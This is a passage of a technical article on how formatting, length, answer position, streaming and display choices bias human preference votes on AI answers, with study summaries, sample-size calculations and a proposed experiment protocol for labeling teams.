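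Zilinskas and colleagues found little evidence to settle whether formatting attracts voters or good models happen to format more. Models with higher ratings did format more (a correlation of 0.60), but the ratings come from the same votes, so either explanation would produce this correlation. Bold text had its largest association among low-rated models, at 20.3%, compared with 13.5% among high-rated ones. This might be because decoration helps weak answers most, or because an organized answer is a better sign of competence among weak models.

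They then compared the rankings with tests that don't depend on votes. If style control mainly removes bias, one might expect the adjusted ranking to agree better with measures of what models can do. For each test, they took the models that also appeared on Compar:IA and calculated how closely the two orders agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Test | Models matched | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
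|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

On these five tests and two others, the ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well than the unadjusted one, but none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. Adjusting for everything lowered the agreement on all seven tests except Aider Polyglot, which covered only ten models.

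This result is evidence that style control does not reveal which models are most capable, but it is much weaker evidence that the adjustment removes quality. The tests mostly cover hard science, mathematics and programming, while people on a voting site also ask for advice, letters and recipes. A model could become more helpful with these requests without scoring higher on GPQA. The comparison also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved most on the public leaderboard, because the researchers could not match them to the capability index.

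Adjusting for formatting slightly improved Compar:IA's agreement with Arena's rankings in all four comparisons, but the improvements were again within the range of chance. Arena also ranks models by popular vote, so this doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is more accurate either.

The findings from separate tasks are probably more informative. Code blocks are associated with winning where people need code, and extra length helps short answers far more than long ones. Both patterns suggest that much of what style control removes is useful. But bold text loses most of its effect after the first turn of a conversation, which is hard to explain unless some of that effect comes from first impressions rather than usefulness. A mixture of bias and quality seems the most likely explanation, though the votes can't show how much of each there is.

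The coefficient for bold could also underestimate the bias if weak answers tended to have more bold text than good ones of the same length. A team that subtracted 19% from the odds of every bolder answer could therefore remove too much or too little.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that voting sites publish both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings and state what the adjustment removes. The distance between a model's two ranks shows how much its position depends on measured presentation, regardless of which rank is more accurate. Teams can do the same with preference labels by reporting how often the longer answer and the more formatted answer win, for each task and for single-turn and multi-turn prompts, before deciding whether to correct anything. Teams that train reward models have particular reason to check, because those models will learn from the votes as they are. Arena's *Product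 Changelog* records that in July 2026 the voting site also began using reward models, built from millions of its users' preferences, to rank models.

LMSYS had already said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and Markdown. The French results supply a specific prediction for such a trial to test. If bold text and headings work as cues, adding them to an answer without changing its content should change votes more after one turn than after several.

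## Testing presentation by experiment, with the content held fixed

To test whether bold text wins votes, a team can take one answer and randomly assign each rater to see it with or without bold. In stored votes, answers with more formatting may also have better content. Random assignment removes that correlation, even for differences nobody thought to measure.

A study of an AI search agent shows how observed patterns can mislead. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found that the agent cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of the search results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But search engines put better pages first. To separate position from quality, the researchers took pairs of pages that supported the same fact, swapped their places in the results, kept everything else the same, and had the agent write its answer again. The higher place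 raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points in one set of pairs and by 0.0 points in a second set of 56. These swaps involved different pages and mostly smaller moves up the list, so they don't reveal exactly how much of the original 42-point gap came from page quality, but they do show that most of it need not have come from position.

### One pair of answers, two arrangements

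In the simplest experiment, a rater compares plain and formatted versions of the same answer side by side. The result is easy to interpret, but a rater who sees the same words twice will probably guess the purpose. A more realistic design uses two different answers to the same prompt, A and B, each in a plain and a formatted version. Half of the raters see A formatted and B plain, and the other half see the reverse. If formatting has no effect, the formatted answer will win half of the time on average, even if A is much better than B.

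Left-right position also needs to be balanced. When testing AI judges, Soumik at first always put the Markdown version first, and later had to add mirrored copies of all 50 pairs to separate a preference for Markdown from a preference for the first answer. Checking for order effects afterwards is a weak substitute for balancing them. *Look Over There! Dynamic Visual Guidance for AI-Narrated Slides* (2026) reports that visual guidance raised comprehension scores by 1.00 point on average, whichever version participants saw first. But with only 24 participants, the 95% interval for the difference between the two orders runs from roughly −1.9 to 1.9 points, so the study could have missed an order effect larger than the benefit.

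The analysis also has to allow for repeated raters and prompts. A suitable regression is:

log-odds(A wins) = q + f × (β + r + s) + λ × left

Here q is A's quality minus B's on that prompt, and f is 1 if A is the formatted answer and −1 if B is. β is the average effect of formatting, and r and s let that effect vary by rater and by prompt. λ is any advantage of the left-hand position (left is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right). When every other term is zero, the odds that the formatted answer wins are e^β.

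### The same answers as text and as speech

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had one group of raters read AI answers and another group listen to the same answers. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, a public collection of conversations between people and 21 language models, and drew a quarter of them from the answer pairs with the largest differences in length. A text-to-speech program read every answer in the same neutral voice, and the researchers replaced any clips that had poor audio.

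Both groups read the earlier conversation as text and received the two answers one after the other. They rated each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then chose a winner or a tie. Listeners had to play each clip to the end once, while readers could skim. Of 106 people recruited in the United States, 12 failed a check by preferring a nonsensical answer. The remaining 94 judged up to 20 pairs each, so each answer received about nine ratings in each medium.

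Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the link was weaker for listeners. The same increase in length went with 4.92 more points in text and 3.52 more in audio. Neither figure isolates the effect of length, because longer answers may also have been better. But the researchers assigned the medium at random, so the difference between the figures is an effect of listening instead of reading. One likely reason is that a listener can't see how long an answer is.

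This result is fragile, since the 95% interval for the difference in the length effect runs from 0.03 to 3.02 points, barely excluding zero. When the researchers tried three other voices on 30 of the prompts, the length effect ranged from 1.83 to 6.68 points, compared with 5.32 for text on the same prompts. Listeners to the most expressive voice were at least as responsive to length as readers were.

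Some of the largest disagreements between readers and listeners are easy to understand. When asked for "an interesting fact about fishes," one model gave three facts and another gave one. Readers preferred the three facts (82 points to 48), while listeners preferred the single fact (91 to 58). In another pair, a reasonable film recommendation ended with invented dialogue. Readers rated this answer about the same as its competitor, but listeners gave it 34 points and the competitor 75. Raters often skip a bad ending when they read, but these listeners had to hear it.

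When listeners chose one answer over the other, their ratings of the two differed by 28 points on average, compared with 42 for readers. A team that counts a win only when the ratings differ by more than a fixed cutoff would therefore record more ties from listeners, even when they had a preference.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

For each prompt, Broukhim and colleagues compared the answer that readers rated higher on average with the one that listeners rated higher. The two groups favored the same answer on 53 of 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance. But two groups of readers wouldn't always agree either, so this result is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would.

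An appendix to the study estimates how often raters using the same medium agree with each other on 30 of the prompts. The researchers repeatedly split each medium's raters into random halves and checked whether the halves favored the same answer. The halves agreed 54% of the time for readers (95% range, 43% to 67%) and 56% of the time for listeners (95% range, 43% to 70%). The researchers treat agreement between text and audio as evidence of a real difference only if it falls below such a range, and the observed 53% is within both.

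However, each half had only four or five raters, and averages from nine raters are less noisy. A rough correction assumes that two panels' rating gaps are normally distributed around zero with correlation r, so the panels pick the same winner with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For readers, 54% agreement implies that r is about 0.13. Doubling the panel raises r to 2r/(1 + r), or about 0.24, and agreement to 58%. The same calculation gives 61% for listeners. So even if the medium made no difference, two full panels might agree on only about 60 of 100 prompts. The observed 53 has a margin of error of about ten, so noise alone could explain it.

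Noise may have been lower in the full set of 100 prompts, though, in which case more of the disagreement is real than this calculation suggests. The 30 prompts all continued an earlier conversation, and readers' average ratings were less reliable on them (0.45, where 1 means no noise) than on the full set (0.74).

Two other results suggest that some of it is real. A regression on the individual ratings fit much better when the effect of audio could vary by prompt, although audio did not favor either answer on average. On the 40 prompts that made sense only with the previous turn, the winner changed 68% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest. Noise alone would change at most about half of the winners, and even if each winner had a 50% chance of changing, a rate of 68% or higher would occur only about 2% of the time. The researchers did not plan this split as a test and offer it only as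 a possible interpretation, so it deserves some caution.

Listening probably changes which answer people prefer on some prompts, but it isn't clear from the data how many of the 47 reversals it caused. A team could estimate this by having two separate panels read the same answers and comparing their agreement with the agreement between readers and listeners.

### Markdown, and how many judgments a test needs

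The 57% preference for Markdown in *Judging the Judges* came from a much smaller test. Two annotators, Soumik and a volunteer, saw the same 30 pairs in random order and picked the version they would rather read and use. One chose Markdown in 63% of pairs and the other in 50%. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

A third annotator picked "Response 1" every time. Because Soumik had randomized the positions, those choices split 14 for Markdown and 16 for prose, so the annotator's carelessness added noise but no bias. Soumik excluded this annotator. A more serious problem is that one of the two remaining annotators designed the study, and annotators can't be blinded to formatting they can see.

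A rough 95% interval for the result is:

57% ± 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 60) = 57% ± 12.5 points, or about 45% to 70%

The check is therefore compatible with no preference, with Markdown winning more than twice as often as plain text, and with the 54% that the Compar:IA votes imply for one standard deviation of extra bold. Even this wide interval assumes that the 60 choices are independent, and it provides little information about raters other than these two.

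How many comparisons would be enough? For an 80% chance of detecting a true share p at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about

n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

| True share for the formatted version | Win odds | Independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.08 | 4,900 |
| 54% | 1.17 | 1,220 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 780 |
| 57% | 1.33 | 400 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 190 |

Even if raters really do prefer Markdown 57% of the time, Soumik would have needed nearly seven times as many judgments to show it.

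Repeated raters and prompts increase these numbers. If each rater makes m judgments and each prompt receives k, the team should multiply n by about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ + (k − 1) × ρ₂

where ρ₁ is the correlation between choices by the same rater and ρ₂ is the correlation between choices on the same prompt. Suppose both are 0.05. For raters, this means that individual rates of choosing the formatted answer have a standard deviation of about 11 points, which seems plausible. With 20 judgments per rater and eight per prompt, the multiplier is 2.3, so 780 comparisons become about 1,800. With ten judgments per rater, it is 1.8, and about 1,400 are enough. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than asking each person for more work. A pilot can replace the assumed 0.05 with a measured value.

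Formatting changes win rates most when the two answers are otherwise close in quality, so teams should test mostly close pairs. For example, if formatting multiplies the odds of winning by 1.22, the formatted version wins 55% of the time when the answers are evenly matched. If one answer would normally win 90% of the time, the formatted version wins only about 52% of the time, averaged over formatting the better answer and formatting the worse one. AI ratings can help find close pairs. Broukhim and colleagues found that one human rating matched the full panel's winner 49% of the time when GPT-4o's scores for two written answers were within about three points, and 78% of the time when the scores were at least 23 points apart.

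Ties also reduce the number of usable choices. Readers called a tie in 36% of comparisons on the 30 follow-up prompts. *Look Over There!* left "no difference" replies out of its significance tests, which is simple but discards information. Counting each tie as half a win keeps every judgment, so when only a few raters have a preference, the result also reflects the many who had none.

### When more than the layout changes

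Length is harder to test than bold because lengthening a text means adding words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, kept a model's answer fixed and varied the explanation that came with it. In one experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions with AI answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words, some with a short one of 24 to 34 words, and others with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Each person saw a question only once, and across participants each question appeared about equally often in every style.

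People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.50. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, with moderate evidence of no difference between the two.

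This is good evidence that additional text can make an answer more convincing without making its reader better informed. But it doesn't isolate length, because the model wrote each explanation separately and the reasoning changed too. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the carts might have different velocities according to one short explanation, but would have the same velocity according to the long one. Most participants also lacked expertise in the subjects, and they judged one answer at a time. Raters who know a subject, or who can compare the long answer with a short one, might be less convinced by the extra text.

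Comparisons between whole interfaces change far more. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of output from Google's models: plain text, Markdown, and a custom web page that a model builds for each prompt. They sampled 100 prompts from LMArena, dropped eight, and sent each comparison to two raters. The custom page beat Markdown 82.8% of the time, and Markdown beat plain text 81.1% of the time. On a second set, made up of information-seeking prompts, the figures were 90.5% and 84.0%.

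Raters saw finished pages, so the minute or two that a page could take to generate did not affect their ratings. The custom pages differed from the Markdown answers in almost every other way. They could include generated images, facts from web searches, and working controls. When asked to explain fractals, for example, the system built a page with sliders for drawing them and a calculator for their dimension. Raters who preferred that page to a Markdown explanation were judging its added content and features as well as its presentation.

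The comparison of Markdown with plain text comes closer to testing formatting, but Leviathan and colleagues do not report keeping the wording the same. The 81% is much higher than the 57% in Soumik's check. Raters may like Markdown far more than those two annotators did, or the Markdown answers may have had better content. An experiment that held the content fixed could distinguish these explanations.

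### Building two versions with the same words

Deleting the Markdown marks from a formatted answer produces a plain version with the same words, but it leaves headings as stray fragments and turns a list of short phrases into a badly written paragraph. Raters would then be comparing good formatting with bad prose. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer as natural prose avoids the fragments but changes the words.

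Selvam and Ghosh had a model turn each web page into a prose version and a structured version at the same time, so neither was an edited copy of the other. A program required the two word counts to be within 25% of each other and the structured version to have at least two headings and two list or table rows. In a separate pass, the model then checked each pair for seven kinds of fidelity, including whether numbers and caveats were preserved. Even so, only 36% of the sentences in the structured versions appeared word for word in the prose versions, so any difference in results could have come from the wording.

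They therefore added a mechanical version. A program took the prose and put each sentence on its own list row, without adding, removing or moving a word, and another check confirmed that the word order was identical for all 113 pages. The same method works for the soft-boiled egg:

> Bring the water to a boil. Lower the egg in with a spoon. Cook it for 6 minutes. Cool it under cold water so that it stops cooking.

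> - Bring the water to a boil.
> - Lower the egg in with a spoon.
> - Cook it for **6 minutes**.
> - Cool it under cold water so that it stops cooking.

A program can also produce a version with only the bold and another with only the list. Assigning all four versions at random lets the team estimate the effects of bold and lists separately, which is difficult with ordinary votes.

In *CITECHOICE*, the mechanical list raised a page's chance of being cited by 6.7 percentage points across all 113 pages. But in a subset of 30 groups of pages, it lowered the chance by 1.7 points, and by 8.3 points when the agent generated its answers again. These results describe an AI's citations and don't predict how human raters would respond. They show that even a well-controlled experiment can give unstable results when the sample is small, so a team should repeat a surprising finding before acting on it.

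Length needs a different approach, since an answer can't be made longer without adding words. Soumik made two kinds of pairs to test AI judges, and both would also work with human raters. In one kind, a model expanded a 64-word answer to about 178 words without adding new facts, so preferring the longer version would mean preferring filler. In the other, a program cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, so preferring the longer version would be reasonable. Pairs made automatically need checking. In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the answer meant to be longer was shorter, so Soumik had to score the pairs by their actual lengths.

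### A sample protocol

A team testing whether bold text and lists bias its raters should set the numbers below, and its rules for excluding raters, before it collects any data.

1. **Answers.** Choose 250 prompts from the team's own labeling queue, each with two answers of similar quality. Edit every answer into plain sentences. A program then makes a formatted version, with one sentence per list row and the most useful phrase in bold, and confirms that the words and their order have not changed.
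2. **Conditions.** For each prompt, four raters see A formatted and B plain, and four see the reverse. Within each group of four, two see A on the left. Nobody sees the same prompt twice.
3. **Size.** Have 100 raters judge 20 pairs each, for 2,000 comparisons. With the multiplier of 2.3, these are worth about 870 independent comparisons, enough to detect 55% against 50%. Recruit 115 people, since about 11% failed the attention check in the text-and-audio study.
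4. **First outcome: choices.** Record how often the formatted answer wins, counting a tie as half a win.
5. **Second outcome: error detection and comprehension.** Have 160 other people read 20 single answers each, half of them formatted, chosen at random. Half of the answers contain a planted error near the end. Readers mark any sentence they think is wrong and answer one question about the content.

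The readers would produce 1,600 readings of flawed answers, 800 in each format. Even if repeated readers and answers halve the effective sample size, the test should detect a rise in the share of errors caught from 50% to 60%. The team needs separate readers because raters who also had to look for errors would start to read the pairs differently. It needs to measure both preference and comprehension because the two can diverge.

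Each rater should see both arrangements, on different prompts, so that a careless group can't end up in one condition. Broukhim and colleagues had this problem in a follow-up that used different raters for each condition. In one condition, 10 of 22 raters used only a narrow part of the scale, compared with 2 of 23 in a similar condition, and this made the differences between answers look smaller than they were.

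The comparison part of the experiment is cheap, at about $600 for 115 raters before platform fees. This estimate assumes the same speed and pay as in the text-and-audio study, where readers took 79 seconds per pair and earned $12 an hour.

The team then applies the first row that fits:

| Formatted answer's share of wins | Effect of formatting on readers | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval entirely between 45% and 55% | Any result | Make no correction for formatting |
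| 95% interval entirely above 50% | They clearly catch more errors or understand more | Keep the formatting and do not penalize it |
| 95% interval entirely above 50% | The data rule out a gain of 10 points in either | Treat the preference as bias: give both answers the same format or correct the labels |
| Anything else | Any result | Collect more judgments |

The first row is an equivalence test, which requires the data to rule out any effect large enough to matter. Broukhim and colleagues ran one on the voices in their study. Raters' decision gaps for a male voice and the original voice differed by only 1.4 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that the two were equivalent.

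The second row is deliberately generous, because raters may like formatting more than it helps them. If readers catch slightly more errors but the formatted answer wins 70% of comparisons with the same content, part of that preference is probably still bias. The team could then look at the pairs where the bold phrase helped readers little.

A reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of labels could learn a preference much smaller than the five-point margin, so a team with that many labels may want a stricter one. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take about four times as many comparisons.

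## Setting up the rating screen

An experiment on bold text measures how it affects raters on one display setup. The same raters might respond differently in a narrower panel or with a different Markdown renderer. A team should therefore choose the display setup before it tests anything, and then keep it fixed.

There is little research on how the display affects labels, so most sensible defaults rest on usability studies and on working out how each setting could fail.

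### The renderer and its version

The best default renderer is the one in the product where people will use the trained model. Raters then see tables and formulas as users will, including any that render incorrectly. A team with no product yet can pick a common open-source renderer. In either case, the team should fix the renderer's version, since an update can change how an old answer looks. It should also display both answers in a comparison with the same copy of the renderer.

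Bold text and simple lists look much the same everywhere, but mathematics, code, tables and links need more care. Models mark formulas in several ways, including dollar signs and backslashes with brackets, and a renderer may recognize only one of them. A renderer that accepts dollar signs can also turn a sentence containing two prices into a garbled formula. Code depends on its indentation, which can also go wrong. In the forum post *O3-mini emitting undocumented format markdown alternative, bad in Playground*, the user _j reported that OpenAI's web page for trying out models broke up o3-mini's code and that the copied text had the wrong indentation. A programmer rating that answer could easily have blamed the model for these problems.

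Raters should be able to open links when an answer relies on its sources. Otherwise they can't check whether a page supports the claim, and an answer with ten links looks better than one with two. This slows rating, because a proper check takes a minute or more. If raters almost never open the links, the team should assume that they are judging the links by appearance.

Models also make their own formatting mistakes. *FMBench* (Wang, Zhou and Ding, 2026) reports that broken nested lists, malformed tables and unclosed code blocks are common, often in answers whose content is mostly correct. FMBench is a set of 1,100 Markdown documents for training and testing models on reorganizing a text without changing its content or order. Its structure score compares summaries of the model's document and a reference document, and the researchers acknowledge that it can miss a misaligned table. The simple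 program checks they suggest are more useful for a rating screen. A program can confirm that every code block closes, that lists nest properly, and that every row of a table has the same number of columns.

Text can pass these checks and still display badly, so a program should also search the rendered page for stray asterisks, number signs and pipes. If these appear more often in one model's answers than in another's, the renderer is probably affecting the labels.

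### Font, line width and scrolling

In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched people rate AI output to find out what got in their way. In this preregistered study at Fraunhofer, a German research organization, 20 people each used one of four rating methods. Two of the methods, choosing between two texts and scoring single texts, had long pages with a separate question for each criterion. In interviews, 70% of the people who used these pages complained about scrolling, because they had to keep going back up to reread the text. Three people across all four methods mentioned problems with font size or line length. Most participants also struggled to find the instructions and definitions, some of which appeared only when the mouse hovered over an icon.

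The researchers then redesigned the page for scoring single texts. They put the source text and the AI text next to each other in a box that stayed in view, limited lines to 60 characters, and roughly halved the length of the page. Five new participants had no complaints about seeing or reading the texts, although one had trouble finding the right answer option after the labels scrolled out of sight.

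The new group took 16 minutes longer on average, mostly because they wrote more about their decisions (177 words each, up from 52). They chose the middle of the five-point scale 33 times, compared with 59 in the first group. But the redesign also changed the scale's labels and added an introduction, so the layout may not be the cause. Agreement between raters rose from 0.965 to 0.975 (1 is perfect), a tiny change for groups of five. Both figures are printed with a confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.26, which contains neither, so the interval must be a mistake. The study provides good evidence about what frustrates raters but only weak evidence that a better page changes their verdicts.

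Sixty characters is still a reasonable default for prose, in the same font and size for both answers. Wide tables and long lines of code can scroll sideways within their own boxes. The team should set the width in characters rather than as a share of the window, because line width changes how much taller a list looks than a paragraph with the same words. For example, 15 list items of eight words each fill 15 lines in any panel wide enough for one item. As a paragraph, the same 120 words fill about 12 lines of 60 characters, but only six lines of 120 characters. The list therefore looks a quarter taller than the paragraph in the narrow panel and two and a half times as tall in the wide one. If list-heavy answers win more often among raters with wide windows, the panel width may well be the reason.

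A rating screen can show long answers in fixed panels with their own scroll bars or in full on one long page. On a long page, raters can see at a glance which answer is longer, but they have to scroll back to reread the prompt. Fixed panels keep the prompt and the voting buttons in view but hide the endings of long answers, which raters already tend to leave unread.

A workable compromise is to display both answers in full when they fit and in panels of equal height when they don't. The buttons stay visible but don't work until the end of each answer has appeared on screen. This adds a few seconds to each judgment, and an impatient rater can still scroll to the bottom without reading. Many votes within a second or two of the buttons becoming active would suggest this is happening.

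### Side by side, in random order

Side-by-side panels let a rater compare two answers without relying on memory. But they also make differences in length easier to see, and Chang and colleagues found that attention falls on different parts of the text in the two panels. When answers appear one after the other, raters may have forgotten details of the first by the time they finish the second. Sequential presentation is necessary for spoken answers, as in the experiment that compared text with audio, and on phones, where two columns don't fit.

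On a computer, showing written answers side by side is the better default because raters have to compare details. A team that also accepts votes from phones should record the layout used for each vote and check whether the longer answer wins equally often in each layout.

The team should also randomize the positions of the answers. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme effect of position. Its extension for the code editor VS Code shows programmers two code suggestions, one above the other. They press Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. Although the extension ordered the suggestions randomly, programmers who accepted one chose the top one 86% of the time.

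Raters took a median of six seconds to choose the top suggestion and nine to choose the bottom one. Chi and colleagues conclude that people were not pressing Tab automatically, but six seconds is also long enough to read only the top suggestion and accept it. Tab, the easier key, always selected the top suggestion, so we can't tell from the votes whether the key or the position mattered more. A rating screen should at least make both answers equally easy to select.

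Random order stops position bias from favoring either model, but the bias still increases the number of votes needed to tell them apart. Suppose one model would win 60% of the time without position bias. A position effect as strong as Copilot Arena's multiplies the odds for the top suggestion by 0.86/0.14, or about 6. The better model then wins 90% of the time when it is on top and 20% when it is below, for an average of 55%. A team would need about 800 votes instead of 190 to detect its lead from win rates alone, or about 400 with a regression that includes position. Copilot Arena's published ranking comes from a regression without a position term, so the real gaps between its models are probably larger than the published ones.

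The record also has to include each response's position. In Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset of human comparisons (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. They may have favored the answer they saw later, but stronger models may also have written Response 2 more often. Annotators also gave Response 2 the higher helpfulness score more often, which fits both explanations. If the team had randomized the order for each rater and stored it, analysts could have told the two explanations apart.

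Another check is to show some pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of AI answers, did this for 10% of its comparisons, and on average more than 90% of human verdicts stayed the same. Someone who always picks the left answer would contradict themselves on every repeated pair, so position alone can have decided only a small share of these verdicts. A careless rater can still go unnoticed in an average, since nine perfectly consistent people and one who always picks left also average 90%. Checking how often each rater picks the left answer is a better way to find such raters, and it costs nothing, while repeats add a tenth to the budget.

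### Streaming or showing both answers at once

Chat products usually stream answers, displaying words as the model generates them. On a rating screen, streaming lets raters start reading the faster model's answer first. A streamed table also appears as raw pipe characters until enough of it has arrived for the renderer to recognize it. Displaying the two answers together once they are complete avoids both problems.

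The evidence on whether speed affects votes is mixed. Scale AI found that preference rose with loading time. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen and Zhu (2026) studied delays on Compar:IA caused by congestion at the companies running the models. Across 324,029 conversations, slower answers had no detectable advantage overall. Congestion delays an answer without giving the model more time to reason, so this study is better evidence about the effect of waiting than Scale AI's result.

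A slow first exchange made visitors less likely to ask a follow-up question. On the same site, bold text was much more strongly associated with winning after one exchange than after several. A slow service may therefore collect more of the votes in which formatting matters most.

Compar:IA also ran a test that other teams could copy. When a prompt came up again, the site randomly either streamed a new answer as usual or showed a stored answer from the same model all at once. The two texts differ, but neither should be better on average because the same model wrote both.

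Raters wait longer if the screen shows only complete answers, and with two answers they have to wait for the slower one. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports delays for a tool that puts chatbots into online studies. Depending on the model and set-up, the median time until the first text appeared was 0.55 to 2.04 seconds with streaming and 1.29 to 3.09 seconds without. The slowest 5% of complete replies took more than 35 seconds with or without streaming.

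Copilot Arena also showed neither suggestion until both were ready, and programmers voted less often when the wait was longer. Chi and colleagues reduced the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by choosing fast pairs of models more often. Slower models still had a slight disadvantage in their regression (coefficient −0.17, interval −0.33 to 0.00). Programmers could not see which suggestion had arrived first, so impatience with the slower model can't explain this. The cause may be another difference between the suggestions, or chance.

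Paid raters don't have to wait if the team generates every answer in advance. For live conversations, showing both answers together is still the better default unless the delay drives too many people away. The screen should record when each answer appeared, because a gap between the two times means the answers weren't shown together.

### Four policies for the answers' own formatting

The team also has to decide what to do with the bold text, lists and tables that the models write.

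| Policy | What raters' choices measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show answers as users will see them | Preference for the whole answer in that product | Includes any presentation bias |
| Strip both to plain text | Preference for content, wording and length | Damages answers that need a table or code |
| Convert both to one house style | Preference for the content after conversion | Conversion can add or remove errors |
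| Pair answers of similar format and length | Preference between answers that look alike | No evidence on which format or length is better |

Showing raters the answers as users will see them is the most valid way to predict what a product's users will prefer, but the models need equal conditions. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *O3-mini API*, the company's reasoning models from the December 2024 version of o1 onward avoided Markdown when developers called them from their own programs. Developers could turn it back on by starting their instructions with "Formatting re-enabled." When o3 and o4-mini came out, a user reported in *`o3` / `o4-mini` Restore Markdown Formatting* that both models returned plain text even with that line. These are the two models whose rankings suffered when Scale AI displayed their answers unaltered. A team should give all models the same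 formatting instruction and count how many answers follow it.

Stripping the Markdown removes any advantage of bold text but leaves differences in length. Labels collected this way suit an assistant that works by text message but are a poor guide for a chat window, where a recipe's steps will appear as a list. The team also has to train the reward model on the same stripped text.

A house style keeps formatting but applies the same rules to both answers. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) describes a similar process for preparing training data. A language model decides whether a set format suits the request and rewrites the answer only if it does. The process exempts some tasks, such as stories and poems, because no standard format fits them. Wang, Zhou and Ding also point out that valid formatting can still be wrong for the request, such as a well-formed table when the user asked for a letter.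 A house style should therefore depend on the task, with numbered lists for steps, tables for comparing several things on the same measures, and paragraphs for letters. The French votes support this, since code blocks helped in coding tasks and hurt in writing tasks.

Rewriting answers, like converting number formats, can lead raters to credit the original model with the editor's changes. Wang, Zhou and Ding warn that rewarding structure too heavily can produce template-like text that omits or distorts what the user asked for. At a minimum, a program should check that the rewritten answers keep every number, and a person should compare a sample of them with the originals. Telling the models to use the house style from the start is simpler, although some answers will not follow it.

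Pairing answers of similar length avoids having to edit them. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdapAlpaca, a length-matched version of the AlpacaEval benchmark, which compares a model's answers with reference answers from GPT-4. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote five references of different lengths, the shortest under 200 words and the longest between 800 and 1,000. Each model answer is then compared with the reference from the same 200-word band.

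Most of the evidence for AdapAlpaca comes from judgments by GPT-4, but people also judged three kinds of GPT-4 answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each kind won.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Ordinary reference, human judges | Ordinary reference, AI judge | Length-matched, human judges | Length-matched, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
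| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Length matching moved every win rate closer to 50%, for both people and the AI judge, and brought their verdicts closer together. This doesn't necessarily mean that matching removed a bias, because a concise answer leaves out information, and so does the concise reference it is now compared with. Matching therefore has the same drawback as statistical length control.

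Writing to a set length can also make an answer worse. The AI judge preferred the longest references to AlpacaEval's original ones 67% of the time, compared with 71% for references of 600 to 800 words. Hu, Song and colleagues acknowledge that shortening or expanding an answer may change its meaning, and that using GPT-4 as both the judge and the writer of the references could introduce bias.

A labeling team can avoid writing to length by generating several answers to each prompt and choosing two that are already similar in length. Word bands are a crude rule because they can match a 210-word answer with a 390-word one but not a 195-word answer with a 205-word one. A limit on the ratio of the two lengths, such as 1.2 to 1, fits better with how people notice differences in size. The extra answers cost little to generate. The more serious drawback is that the labels contain no evidence on whether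 50 words would have served the user better than 500.

For a chat product, the best default is to show raters the answers as users will see them, and to collect a smaller set of labels on the same prompts using pairs matched for format and length. If a model wins in one set and loses in the other, the format or length of its answers probably explains much of the difference.

### Replacing an old screen with a new one

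A better screen can produce less consistent labels at first. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) tested a new interface at Google with six trained annotators who had spent six months picking the best of five summaries on an older screen. The new screen had more readable text and highlighted a chosen word wherever it occurred in the article and the summaries. Average agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.59 on the old screen and 0.46 on the new one.

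The lower agreement can't be attributed to the screen alone, because the task changed too. On the new screen, annotators ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked instead of picking one. Gooding and colleagues suggest that this was more demanding, and that the annotators were not yet used to the tool. Agreement on the last 100 annotations was 0.52, which supports the second explanation but is still below the old figure. The articles came in two batches of 500, so a harder second batch may also have contributed.

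All six annotators said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it and another highlighted 509 words. The researchers suspect that people may praise a new tool because they work for the team that built it, so usage logs are a better guide to whether the tool is useful.

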